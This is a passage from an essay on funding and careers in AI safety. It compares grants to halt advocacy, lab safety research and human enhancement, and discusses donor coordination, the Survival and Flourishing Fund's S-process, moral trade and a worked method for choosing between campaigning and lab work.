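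The Survival and Flourishing Fund, which is smaller, gives more detail about the grants it recommends. Its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* lists most of the $34.3 million it recommended that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, give in 2025. By one outside count, about $29 million was for work on AI.

### The money by route

The table lists some of that fund's grants alongside other recent gifts. The figures for the other gifts come from MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) and Canelakes's *'Voluntary, revocable'* (2026).

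| Route | Recipient | Donor | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halt advocacy | MIRI | Moskovitz, 2026 | $10 million |
| Halt advocacy | MIRI | Anonymous donor, 2026 | $2.9 million |
| Halt advocacy | MIRI | About 350 donors, December 2025 | $1.8 million |
| Halt advocacy | MIRI | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $1.6 million |
| Managed slowdown | AI Futures Project | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $2.0 million |
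| Enhancement | Ovelle Bio, a fertility company | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $0.7 million |
| Enhancement | Winners of a special round | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2026 | $2–4 million planned |
| Technical safety | Redwood Research | Coefficient Giving | $36 million |
| Technical safety | FAR AI | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $0.9 million |
| Technical safety | METR | Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $0.5 million |
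| AI safety politics | Public First Action | Anthropic, 2026 | $40 million |

Halt advocacy looks better funded than its supporters' complaints suggest, but all the money in those four rows went to MIRI. Moskovitz's gift alone would pay for PauseAI's British chapter at its present size for about 70 years. Neither PauseAI nor ControlAI appears in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's list, though the list is incomplete.

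The categories are rough. MIRI still does a little alignment research, and the AI Futures Project makes forecasts as well as plans. Ovelle belongs under enhancement only because better fertility technology might help enhance human intelligence. The biggest omission is AI companies' spending on their own safety staff, whose work hardly needs donors because their employers pay for it.

Two other funders are hard to classify. The Future of Life Institute gives grants but also campaigns, and it organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. The Long-Term Future Fund mostly makes small grants to individuals and new groups.

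Enhancement gets the least funding, perhaps because funders think AI will arrive too soon for it to matter. But the Survival and Flourishing Fund set aside about a tenth of its planned 2026 grants for a round on human self-enhancement. The fund argues that more intelligent humans could keep pace with AI "both economically and ecologically", which differs from hoping they will solve alignment. The round also covers philosophical research on how people should use such technology, so only part of the money will go to laboratory work.

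### Reasons for holding back

Some people who advise donors doubt that a halt is desirable. A writer at Astral Codex Ten, who recommends grants, calls preventing technological progress "historically one of the worst possible bets". He thinks that a little of it causes needless poverty and death, and that a lot can trap a civilisation in pessimism. He also fears extinction, so he favours Plan A's controlled advance. He has recommended grants for technology to monitor data centres, which a halt would need as much as Plan A would, so people who oppose a halt can still provide some of what its campaigners need.

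American law makes some campaigning harder to fund than research. A charity may lobby only within limits and may not support candidates, and a private foundation that earmarks a grant for lobbying faces a tax on it. The lobbying rules cover asking a senator to vote for a ban, but usually not teaching the public about superintelligence. Donors can instead give to a separate advocacy organisation, usually without a tax deduction. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended $772,000 for the Center for AI Safety's advocacy arm and $289,000 for the center itself.

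Political exposure may deter more donors than the law does. In a Stanford student newspaper article, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative*, Wang (2026) accuses effective altruists, whose movement looks for the most beneficial ways to give, of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-imposed slowdown. Wang describes a network of philanthropic funds, research groups and political committees. Political donors of every kind coordinate, which isn't improper in itself. But a treaty would need Republican votes, and Moskovitz is one of the biggest Democratic donors in the country, according to the *New York Times* article quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). Opponents can easily present anything he pays for as partisan.

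Effective altruists also remember Sam Bankman-Fried, a leading backer of the movement who went to prison for fraud after charities had counted on his money. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* reports that Sam Anschell, who works at Coefficient, urged charities in February 2026 to prepare for more press attention and invest in "high-integrity conduct". He was advising charities in general, so this is evidence that funders worry about reputation, but only weak evidence about why a funder might avoid a protest group.

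### MIRI asks for $6 million

It is also hard to tell whether advocacy works, and this caused trouble for MIRI in December 2025, when it held its first fundraiser in six years. MIRI expected to spend about $7.1 million that year and have $10 million left. It set a target of $6 million to bring its reserves to $16 million, enough for two years at its planned spending. The Survival and Flourishing Fund offered to match the first $1.6 million of donations.

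By the deadline MIRI had raised $3.4 million, including matching funds, or 57% of its target. Nearly a third of the $1.8 million from individual donors arrived on the last day of the year. More than half of the donors were new. MIRI had changed its whole strategy since its last fundraiser, and cryptocurrency prices, which had helped to raise its income in earlier booms, were down. The shortfall is therefore weak evidence that donors thought a halt was hopeless.

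In January an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million to complete the target, and Moskovitz gave $10 million shortly afterwards. Those two gifts make up about four-fifths of the $16.3 million total, and the other 350 donors gave the rest. MIRI said it had roughly tripled its reserves.

The matching grant came from an equally small group. A three-person panel that the Survival and Flourishing Fund had set up to consider freedom recommended $1.56 million of it. Malo Bourgon and Nate Soares of MIRI were also evaluators for the fund that year, which looks like a conflict of interest, but they sat on a separate six-person panel that recommended only the other $46,000. The freedom panel's support for MIRI is striking because critics often fear that a halt would concentrate power.

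Some prospective donors wanted more evidence before they gave, and one asked for a list of what MIRI had produced and spent over several years. The same donor suggested that keeping research secret was a poor way to raise money from the public. A MIRI employee replied that the main reason for not giving donors a detailed account was that the institute wanted to try many unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in advance. The employee said that donors who wanted to buy a specific, measurable product should give MIRI less.

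The donor then asked which projects had succeeded and how MIRI knew. Speaking personally, the employee named the Agent Foundations research and the 2025 book as clear successes, and said an ambitious research push in 2020 and 2021 had been worth trying but had produced essentially nothing. The employee also said that MIRI staff's estimates of a project's chance of working seemed about right, but gave no figures.

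Donors could check that last claim most easily. If MIRI published its forecasts for past projects alongside the results, donors could judge its record without committing MIRI to a fixed list of future work. They would still have to guess how much the book had changed the chance of a halt. It was a bestseller, and MIRI says members of Congress told it the book had influenced their thinking, but MIRI admitted it was too early to say how much action would follow.

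Another critic objected that MIRI was competing for money that could help the world's poorest people, farm animals or other AI safety groups. The critic argued that MIRI needed much closer scrutiny because Yudkowsky had made mistakes about how AI would develop and his preferred policy could lead to war. Such scrutiny is reasonable for any group with such large aims, but donors should also apply it to an AI company's safety team, whose work could make matters worse too.

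### Donors with ties to Anthropic

Holly Elmore of PauseAI US has accused Coefficient of not funding her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer, which discloses that Coefficient is its own main funder.

Open Philanthropy and Anthropic have close links. Moskovitz was one of Anthropic's first investors and observed its board meetings, and Karnofsky co-founded Open Philanthropy before he joined Anthropic. These links don't show why a particular application failed. A funder might turn down a protest group because it doubts that protests work.

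Moskovitz has since distanced himself from Anthropic. Jacobine quotes him as saying that he and Tuna invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that the company and its competitors should slow down. In early 2025 the couple moved their shares to a nonprofit so that they would not profit personally. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. The move reduces the conflict of interest but may not remove it, because if the nonprofit makes grants, it will have more to give away when Anthropic's share price rises.

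In October 2025, Coefficient responded to broader worries about its dominance. It acknowledged that it held a "concentrated share" of philanthropic funding for AI safety and asked other donors to correct its blind spots, but it did not address Elmore's charge.

The $10 million for MIRI is the best evidence against her explanation. A donor who wanted above all to protect Anthropic would be unlikely to give that much to an organisation trying to shut down Anthropic's main business. However, MIRI credits the gift to Moskovitz himself, so it is weaker evidence of how Coefficient's staff choose among applicants. MIRI's two best-known large donors, Moskovitz and Tallinn, have both held stakes in Anthropic. Tallinn hesitated before investing because it might signal approval, and he discussed the matter with Soares and Yudkowsky.

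Redwood Research, one of the groups that watch AI companies, helped investigate the Hugging Face break-in and relies partly on Coefficient's $36 million. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of AI is coming to depend on the market value of the companies being scrutinized, because so much of the next wave of donations will be in their shares. If those shares crashed, these groups could lose money just as the companies were cutting their own safety budgets.

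### The Anthropic fortunes

Anthropic went public in November 2026 at $83 a share, which valued it at about $1.5 trillion. The estimates in the table, which Canelakes collected, use different share prices because the price moved by more than $30 in the first three days of trading.

| Source of money | Estimated value | When it could arrive |
|---|---|---|
| The company's Public Benefit Fund | $74 billion at $87.64 a share | No timetable yet |
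| Shares pledged by staff | $23 billion at about $95 | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| The company's match for staff pledges | About $53 billion at about $95 | Depends on the staff pledges |
| The seven founders' pledge of 80% of their shares | $112 billion at $83 | Up to a year after the sale, and the founders can withdraw it |

Even a tiny fraction of the pledged money would greatly increase funding for the smaller routes. If staff gave 0.1% of their pledged shares to halt groups, those groups would receive $23 million, more than three times what MIRI spent in 2025. One percent would be almost seven times the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round. But some of the money may sit for years in donor-advised funds, accounts that let people take a tax deduction now and choose a charity later. These accounts also can't pay for election campaigns.

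The founders haven't decided who will receive their money, or when. Their chief executive, Dario Amodei, has explained the pledge by his fear of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Fortune, 2026), which has little to do with alignment. A founder who shares that worry might well prefer to fight poverty. According to Pollard, at least one founder plans to give to a government savings programme for children.

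Anthropic's gifts so far fit the same pattern. It has committed $200 million to studying and easing AI's effects on jobs, $150 million to a fellowship that helps charities use AI, and $50 million to charities around San Francisco. The $40 million for Public First Action is policy spending, but the group supports AI safeguards far weaker than a halt, and candidates who favour them. Transformer reports that by March 2026 the company's employees had also given $401,250 to four such candidates.

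A Transformer journalist expects staff donations to favour alignment research, outside evaluations and moderate policy work, and thinks PauseAI and MIRI are unlikely to get much. This is an inference, because few employees have said publicly where they will give. Karnofsky has written that staff could become a major source of money for the nonprofits that might review Anthropic's safety claims. He has also argued for measures that reduce risk without slowing companies down, which critics consider a convenient belief for someone in his position.

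Watchdogs will have to decide which gifts to accept from AI companies and their employees. METR takes no money from AI companies, their executives or the people it deals with directly on major risk decisions. Epoch AI accepts money from the companies. FAR AI, the Center for AI Safety and MIRI had no published policy in March on gifts from employees. MIRI could probably take such gifts with little damage to its reputation, since nobody is likely to think it favors the industry, but an evaluator would risk more damage.

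Anthropic employees may also donate differently than Transformer expects. Two of the company's senior safety researchers have said publicly that they fear disaster, and someone who shares their fear but won't resign could pay others to campaign for a halt. But an employee who still holds most of their shares would lose a lot of money if the campaign succeeded, so such a donation would be unusual.

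In December 2025, Jeff Kaufman, who works on detecting biological threats, argued that if much more money is coming to the causes smaller donors support, their dollars will do more good before it arrives. This is a strong reason to give early to a group that Anthropic's staff will probably support. The argument is weaker for PauseAI, which may still be short of money in 2028, unless the donor expects the decisive AI systems to arrive before then.

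### Low odds or other limits

A small grant to a halt campaign is poor evidence that the funder thinks a halt is unlikely. In the survival model, campaigning is the better use of money for the pessimist if it adds at least 1.7 percentage points to the chance of a halt for every point that safety research would add to the chance of survival without a halt. The optimist thinks a halt is equally unlikely, but would need campaigning to add at least 6.3 points. A funder who is fairly hopeful about alignment could therefore reject most halt campaigns while believing that they influenced governments.

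Budgets also affect how much groups receive. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round* (2025) recommends grants beyond those that Tallinn had agreed to pay for, in the hope that other donors will fund them. An organisation can thus get less than the evaluators think it should. The fund's matching pledges have a similar purpose, since they reward groups for finding more than one source of money.

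Coefficient Giving seems to lack people more than money. *Project Tailwind*, its open call for founders to start ambitious AI safety projects, claims that there are critical problems "that no one owns". Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if both Anthropic and OpenAI go public. Money on that scale would not help the field if it can't find people to spend it well.

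Before its fundraiser, MIRI didn't know whether it could afford one or two new communications staff or many more. It now has about $26 million and plans to spend $8 million a year, which covers three years of work, so its next limit is how quickly it can hire. Another £100,000 would hardly change its plans, but would roughly double the budget of the British chapter of PauseAI, a protest group. A donor who wants a halt and has that much to give should look first at the smaller protest groups, and ask them the same questions about their record that MIRI found so hard to answer.

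## Dividing effort among people who disagree about the odds

The best career choice, like the best donation, depends on which routes other people have already chosen, and those people often disagree about each route's odds of success.

### Why a community spreads its bets

This example uses the pessimist and the optimist from the earlier table and assumes, again for illustration, that each extra team on a route adds 70% as much as the team before it. The pessimist expects the first campaign team to add 0.55 percentage points to the chance of survival and the first lab team to add 0.475. A second campaign team would add only 0.385, so after one team has gone to campaigning, the next should go to a lab. With ten teams, pessimists would do best to send five to each route. Optimists would do best to send eight to labs and two to campaigning, even though they think the first lab team does more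 than six times as much good as the first campaign team.

Each member can therefore commit to one route while the community backs both. A pessimist who finds five campaign teams and three lab teams should join a lab, even though their views haven't changed. But this result depends on how fast returns fall. If each team added 95% as much as the one before, the optimists should send all ten teams to labs.

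Differences in skill also lead people to choose different routes. An engineer who is five times better at research than at campaigning should do research, unless an hour of good campaigning is worth more than five hours of good research.

Uncertainty about which route is best is a weaker reason to divide effort than it seems. Investors diversify because losing everything would hurt them more than an equal gain would help. That reason doesn't apply to a community trying to maximise humanity's chance of survival, because humanity either survives or doesn't. If every extra team on the best route did as much good as the first, the whole community should join that route, however unsure everyone was. Uncertainty matters mainly because people can shift their effort as they learn more. If a halt came unexpectedly in 2029, a community that had kept a small enhancement programme going could expand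 it at once, while one that had dropped the subject would have to start again.

### When averages mislead

When members disagree, averaging their estimates and following the result can easily go wrong. Suppose a community asks a political strategist and an alignment researcher where to send its next team. The table gives illustrative answers. As before, *p* is the chance of a halt, and *h* and *n* are the chances of survival with and without one.

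| | Campaign adds to *p* | *h* − *n* | Campaign adds to survival | Lab team adds to survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist | 2 points | 10 points | 0.2 points | 0.25 points |
| Researcher | 0.2 points | 60 points | 0.12 points | 0.25 points |
| Average of their inputs | 1.1 points | 35 points | 0.385 points | 0.25 points |

Both advisers recommend the lab. The strategist thinks the campaign could work but a halt would barely help, while the researcher thinks a halt would help enormously but the campaign won't work. Averaging their inputs favors the campaign, while averaging their final answers gives the campaign 0.16 points and still favors the lab. But if each is right about their own subject, the strategist about the campaign's chances and the researcher about the value of a halt, the campaign is worth 2 × 60% = 1.2 points. That is nearly five times as much as the lab team, so both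 advisers were wrong to recommend the lab.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls agreement spurious when people favour the same act for incompatible reasons. He uses this idea to criticise the Pareto principle, the economists' rule that society should prefer whatever all its members prefer. He imagines a poor country whose people all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some hope it will bring in so many foreign goods and people that a way of life they consider backward will end. The rest love that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little convenience. Mongin argues that an international organisation that has offered to pay for the bridge can't use this agreement to justify building it, because people's reasons for wanting the bridge contradict each other.

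Campaigns often rely on people who support the same policy for different reasons. One senator may vote for limits on AI research as a first step towards a halt, and another because she thinks they will make a halt unnecessary. A campaigner can accept both votes, but will probably lose one of them when the effect of the law becomes clear.

Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004), in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, defend a narrower version of the Pareto principle. They describe two gentlemen who agree to a duel. Each values winning at 1, losing at −5 and not fighting at zero, so each must be more than 83% sure of winning, and they can't both be right. They would respect unanimous agreement only about choices for which everyone accepts the same probabilities. They prove that a society that follows this rule and makes consistent choices must use a weighted average of its members'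 probabilities and a weighted sum of their values. If the duellists are equally confident, weighting them equally gives each a 50% chance of winning, so the duel is worth −2 to each.

Their proof does support averaging, but of each person's complete picture of the world, which gives 0.16 points for the two advisers rather than 0.385. The proof doesn't determine how much weight each person deserves, and an equal average ignores that one adviser knows politics and the other knows alignment.

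*Bayesian social aggregation*, a 2024 paper in *Theoretical Economics*, raises the related objection that when people hold private information, even the narrower rule can force society to follow a shared preference that everyone would drop if they pooled what they knew. An example of Mongin's shows how wrong a shared opinion can be. Two people each draw a ball from an urn, look at it and put it back. Suppose 5% of the balls are white and both people happen to draw one. If someone asks each of them privately how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn was even, each will say 5%, the chance that the other also drew white. The average is therefore 5%. But anyone who hears both answers can work out that both balls were white, so the number is certainly even.

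A community should therefore compare its members' reasons for their estimates before averaging them. Some disagreement will remain, and the combined estimate will then depend on the type of average used. Survival estimates of 5% and 70% have an ordinary average of 37.5%, but averaging their log-odds gives about 26%.

### Two donors who watch each other

Donors also react to one another's gifts. One donor might have $30 million and want 80% of all the money to go to halt advocacy and 20% to lab-related research, while another has $10 million and wants the reverse. Of the combined $40 million, the larger donor wants $32 million to go to halt advocacy and the smaller donor wants $8 million to, with the rest going to research. Each can ignore the other and give by a fixed split, or top up whichever route is short of the total they want. The table shows how much goes to each route, in millions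 of dollars.

| | Smaller donor gives 20/80 | Smaller donor tops up |
|---|---|---|
| **Larger donor gives 80/20** | 26 and 14 | 24 and 16 |
| **Larger donor tops up** | 32 and 8 | 30 and 10 |

Topping up brings each donor closer to their preferred total whatever the other does, so they will probably end with $30 million for halt advocacy and $10 million for research. Under fixed splits, the totals were $26 million and $14 million, with the larger donor giving $6 million to research and the smaller donor giving $2 million to halt advocacy. When each moves that money to their favourite route, halt advocacy gains $4 million overall. This benefits the larger donor, who had more money to move. Each donor now funds only one route, so they look like extremists, although both want a mixture.

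The smaller donor wants to return to 26 and 14, but the larger one has no reason to agree, because moving any dollar between the two routes brings the total closer to one donor's ideal and further from the other's. Each also wants to see the other's gift before deciding, so both may wait until the last moment while the groups they support can't hire anyone. An agreement fixing both gifts in advance would at least end the waiting.

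It could do more if the smaller donor had something else to offer. At 30 and 10, the larger donor is already close to their ideal, so moving another $1 million to research would probably leave them only slightly worse off and help the smaller donor a great deal. In return, the smaller donor could pay for another project that the larger one values.

### Trades and bets

In *Moral Trade*, Ord (2015) studies bargains between people with different values. In one example, a supporter and an opponent of gun control each plan to give $1,000 to rival campaigns. The gifts would roughly cancel out, so both prefer to send the $2,000 to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The bargain can still work if each thinks their own campaigners are twice as effective as the other side's. Each then values the two campaign gifts together at $500 for their own cause, and prefers Oxfam if a dollar there does more than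 a quarter as much good as a dollar for their campaign.

Supporters of halt advocacy and lab research can gain from a trade even though the two kinds of work don't cancel out. For example, one donor may favour halt advocacy and another lab research, each firmly thinking that the other's route achieves nothing. If both think a dollar for chip monitoring does 60% as much good as a dollar for their own route, neither will fund monitoring on their own. But if each moves $1 million from their own route to monitoring, together they fund $2 million of it, which each values as much as $1.2 million spent on their own route.

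People can trade work as well as money. Suppose an engineer believes only in a halt and an organiser believes only in lab research, and each is five times better at the other's cause than at their own. If they swap, each sees five times as much of the work they believe in. Few people could work for long on a cause they don't believe in. A lobbyist who privately thought a halt was pointless would also struggle to answer officials honestly. The swap would work better for jobs such as accounting or building software, where nobody needs to ask what the employee believes.

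Ord thinks the main practical obstacle is trust. Each side needs to know that the other has kept the bargain, which receipts or a deposit can help show. Each also needs to know that the other wouldn't have done the same thing anyway, which is much harder to check. A donor who already planned to pay for chip monitoring has a reason to hide that plan. The law can also be an obstacle. In 2012 a website called Repledge offered to pair off donations to the two main American parties and send the matched money to charity. It closed before any trades took place, after the Federal Election Commission tied 3–3 on a request for legal advice.

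Trades based on different forecasts need more care than trades based on different values. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013) argue in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* that tastes can't be wrong, but that when people trade because their beliefs conflict, at least one of them may be mistaken. They would approve a deal only if everyone prefers it and a single set of beliefs could justify it for everyone. The monitoring deal passes because, under either donor's beliefs, $2 million of monitoring does more good than the gifts it replaces.

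A simple bet between donors who disagree about the odds adds no money to the field. Suppose one donor sees a 40% chance that Congress will limit automated AI research by the end of 2027, and another sees a 10% chance. The first pays the second $250,000 for a promise of $1 million if the law passes. Each expects to gain $150,000, but the bet only moves money between them.

People can still learn from bets. Both sides have to state a precise forecast, and the better forecaster ends up with more money to give. The donors could also stake their grants. If the law fails, the supporter of a halt moves $1 million to research, and if it passes, the supporter of research moves $1 million to halt advocacy. Both might accept this even if they had the same forecast, because they would learn something from the result about which route works. They can't usefully bet on extinction, since a pessimist who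 won would not be alive to collect, so they have to bet on earlier events about which they disagree.

### The S-process

A donor who trusts several advisers with different views can let each of them direct part of the money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) does this through its S-process, short for "simulation process".

Organisations apply, and the funder chooses a group of evaluators. For each applicant, each evaluator enters a curve showing how much good another dollar would do as the applicant receives more. In one earlier round, evaluators set the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the shape of the curve in between. The software then simulates the evaluators taking turns to give a small sum, $1,000 in that round, to whichever applicant they think would use it best, given what it has already received.

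The evaluators look at the results, vote on which disagreements to discuss, and revise their curves over several meetings. Meanwhile, the funder enters separate curves for the evaluators, which determine how much money each evaluator directs. At the end, the funder can adjust the grants and make others that the process didn't recommend.

The fund says the process favours applicants that at least one evaluator is excited about. Suppose three evaluators rate a halt campaign 9, 0 and 0 out of 10, and all rate a research project 5. The research would have the higher average, 5 to 3, but if the evaluators take turns choosing what to fund, the campaign's one supporter can fund it. This suits a field in which most projects will fail and nobody knows which ones. It also lets each evaluator choose according to their own view of the world instead of a blend of everyone's.

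In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund added a simulated evaluator that used the average of everyone's curves. The fund reports that this evaluator recommended nearly three-quarters of FAR AI's grant but nothing for MIRI. Other evaluators' money may already have covered what it would have given MIRI, so the zero doesn't show that MIRI had no value on the average curve. But the contrast suggests that a donor who followed the average would give less to halt campaigners and more to technical safety groups that nobody strongly dislikes.

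The discussions help with the problem in Mongin's urn, because evaluators hear one another's reasons before settling on their numbers. The two donors' problem remains, because an evaluator who expects a colleague to fund MIRI can enter a low value for it and spend the money elsewhere. The process therefore depends on evaluators reporting their views honestly even when they could gain by misreporting them.

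### When one group can harm everyone

Letting one enthusiast fund a project works well if a bad project merely wastes money, but it is dangerous if a bad project can damage everyone's prospects. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers people who all want the common good and can each take some step alone. If each acts on their own judgement, somebody will take the step more often than is best. *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse* (Armstrong, 2016) compares this with auctions, where the winner has probably paid too much because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

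Suppose ten groups are each considering a publicity stunt that would make a treaty less likely. Each has a 10% chance of wrongly thinking it would help. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one group goes ahead. If the groups agree to act only if at least six are in favour, the chance falls to about one in 7,000. The real benefit would be smaller, because people in this field read the same essays and tend to make the same mistakes.

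Bostrom and his co-authors propose a principle of conformity that would discourage people from acting alone. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, an online essay, replies that they concede history doesn't clearly support it. Conformity can also block good ideas. If any of ten groups could veto a good idea, and each had a 10% chance of wrongly disliking it, they would block it 65% of the time. Yudkowsky's 2023 article in *TIME* might never have appeared if he had needed everyone's approval. A whistleblower may also know something that the majority doesn't.

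The sensible compromise depends on whether people can undo the harm. A group that wants to try a new leaflet can print it. Before it does something that others can't reverse, such as tying a treaty to one political party or publishing a method that makes dangerous AI easier to build, it should tell the other groups what it knows and ask for their estimates. If most of them still think the step would do harm, that is strong evidence that the group has misjudged it. The S-process has a weaker safeguard that lets evaluators publicly disown a grant. The fund marks each such objection with an asterisk, a convention it explained in 2023. Its 2025 list includes a grant to Ovelle Bio, the fertility company, despite two such objections.

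AI development has the same structure, because several companies decide separately whether it is safe to train the next model, and the least worried company sets the pace. Commercial pressure makes this worse than in the original argument, which assumed that everyone was trying to do good. A halt would prevent the most optimistic developer from deciding for everyone.

### When the bets get in each other's way

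Ordinary, well-meant work on one route can also interfere with another. A company's safety researcher may tell a senator's staff that models are becoming more reliable and that modest rules would help. The next day a campaigner tells them that superintelligence will kill everyone. Both may be honest, but the staff can't judge between them and may conclude that the experts disagree and the senator should wait.

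Interference can change how a community should divide its people. If the pessimists already have one campaign team, a lab team would add 0.475 points and a second campaign team 0.385, a difference of 0.09. If the lab team's public statements would reduce the campaign's effect by more than 0.09 points, or about a sixth, the community should send both teams to campaign. One well-known researcher could cause a loss that small by telling a hearing that a halt was unnecessary.

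The two groups can address this by saying more about what they already agree on, and shouldn't settle on a message that one of them doesn't believe. Lab staff can admit that nobody has shown that today's safety methods would work on superintelligence, as Evan Hubinger of Anthropic has nearly done. Campaigners can admit that current models may be fairly safe. A senator who heard both points from both groups would understand that they disagree mainly about what to do before the dangerous models arrive.

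Grants can also work against each other. A campaign that persuades safety staff to resign undoes the work of a donor who pays to train people for those jobs. Each side can defend its choice, but a donor who supports both should ask whether the campaign is persuading people to leave the jobs that the other grant trained them for.

Some measures help nearly every camp, and a useful test for them is whether they raise at least one of *p*, *h* and *n* without lowering the others. Legal protection for whistleblowers raises *n* by making companies more careful and *p* by giving campaigners evidence. It also raises *h*, because inspectors would need it during a halt. Government testing of unreleased models passes the test for similar reasons, unless officials treat a good result as proof that the next model will be safe too. Chip tracking and MIRI's "off switch" also pass, and they help people who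 work on enhancement and need a halt to last.

Rules that make companies publish their training methods fail the test, because the camps disagree about whether such rules would help or harm. Camps that want to work together should leave these disputes out of a joint campaign, and each can argue for its own view separately.

### How one person can use an estimate

Someone choosing a job can do the calculation on one page. They write down *p*, *h* and *n*, then how much a year of their own work would add to *p* by campaigning and to *n* in a lab, and any side effects. One person's effects are tiny, so they are easier to express in chances per million. As before, only what a replacement wouldn't have achieved counts.

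In the table's illustrative case, campaigning would add 1 × 40% = 0.4 in a million to the chance of survival. Lab work would add 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 in a million, minus 0.04 because it makes a halt less likely, which leaves 0.68, so the lab is the better choice. The third column shows how far each estimate would have to change, with the others held fixed, for campaigning to become better.

| Quantity | Estimate | Campaigning is better if it is | Evidence that would move it |
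|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a halt (*p*) | 10% | Above 45% | American and Chinese officials begin talks on verification |
| Survival with a halt (*h*) | 70% | Above 95% | Governments show that they can find hidden chips |
| Survival without a halt (*n*) | 30% | Below 5% | Safety methods fail on the next generation of models |
| Campaigning adds to *p* | 1 per million | Above 1.7 | Briefed legislators act more often than similar ones still waiting for a briefing |
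| Lab work adds to *n* | 0.8 per million | Below 0.49 | The company ignores its safety team's findings |
| Lab work takes from *p* | 0.1 per million | Above 0.8 | Officials cite the company's safety staff as a reason not to act |

The third column shows which estimates are worth arguing about. This person could read about the politics of a halt for months, triple their estimate of *p*, and still go to the lab, unless the reading also changed their view of what a campaigner can achieve. Their choice depends far more on the two estimates of what their own work would add, which are the ones people most often guess. A few weeks of volunteering with a campaign and some frank conversations with a company's current and former staff would probably teach them more than another essay on the probability of doom.

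Several estimates can also be slightly wrong at once. If campaigning added 1.3 per million and lab work 0.6, the two changes together would put campaigning slightly ahead, at 0.52 to 0.50, though neither would do so alone. Anyone whose choice flips after two changes this small should treat it as close to a tie and choose based on skill, enjoyment or family needs.

Other people's opinions should count in the calculation, but more for some estimates than for others. A lobbyist's view, for example, should count for a lot in estimating what campaigning adds and much less in estimating *n*. The person should also check how many others have recently made the same choice, because each additional person reduces how much the next can add.

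They should write down in advance what would change their mind, and by when, because people who have taken a job find it easy to explain away bad news about it. The person in the table might take the lab job and plan to review the choice at the end of 2027. If by then the safety team's findings had not changed any release, training run or other company's practice, they could reasonably halve their estimate of what lab work adds, from 0.8 to 0.4 per million, which would be enough to make campaigning the better choice.
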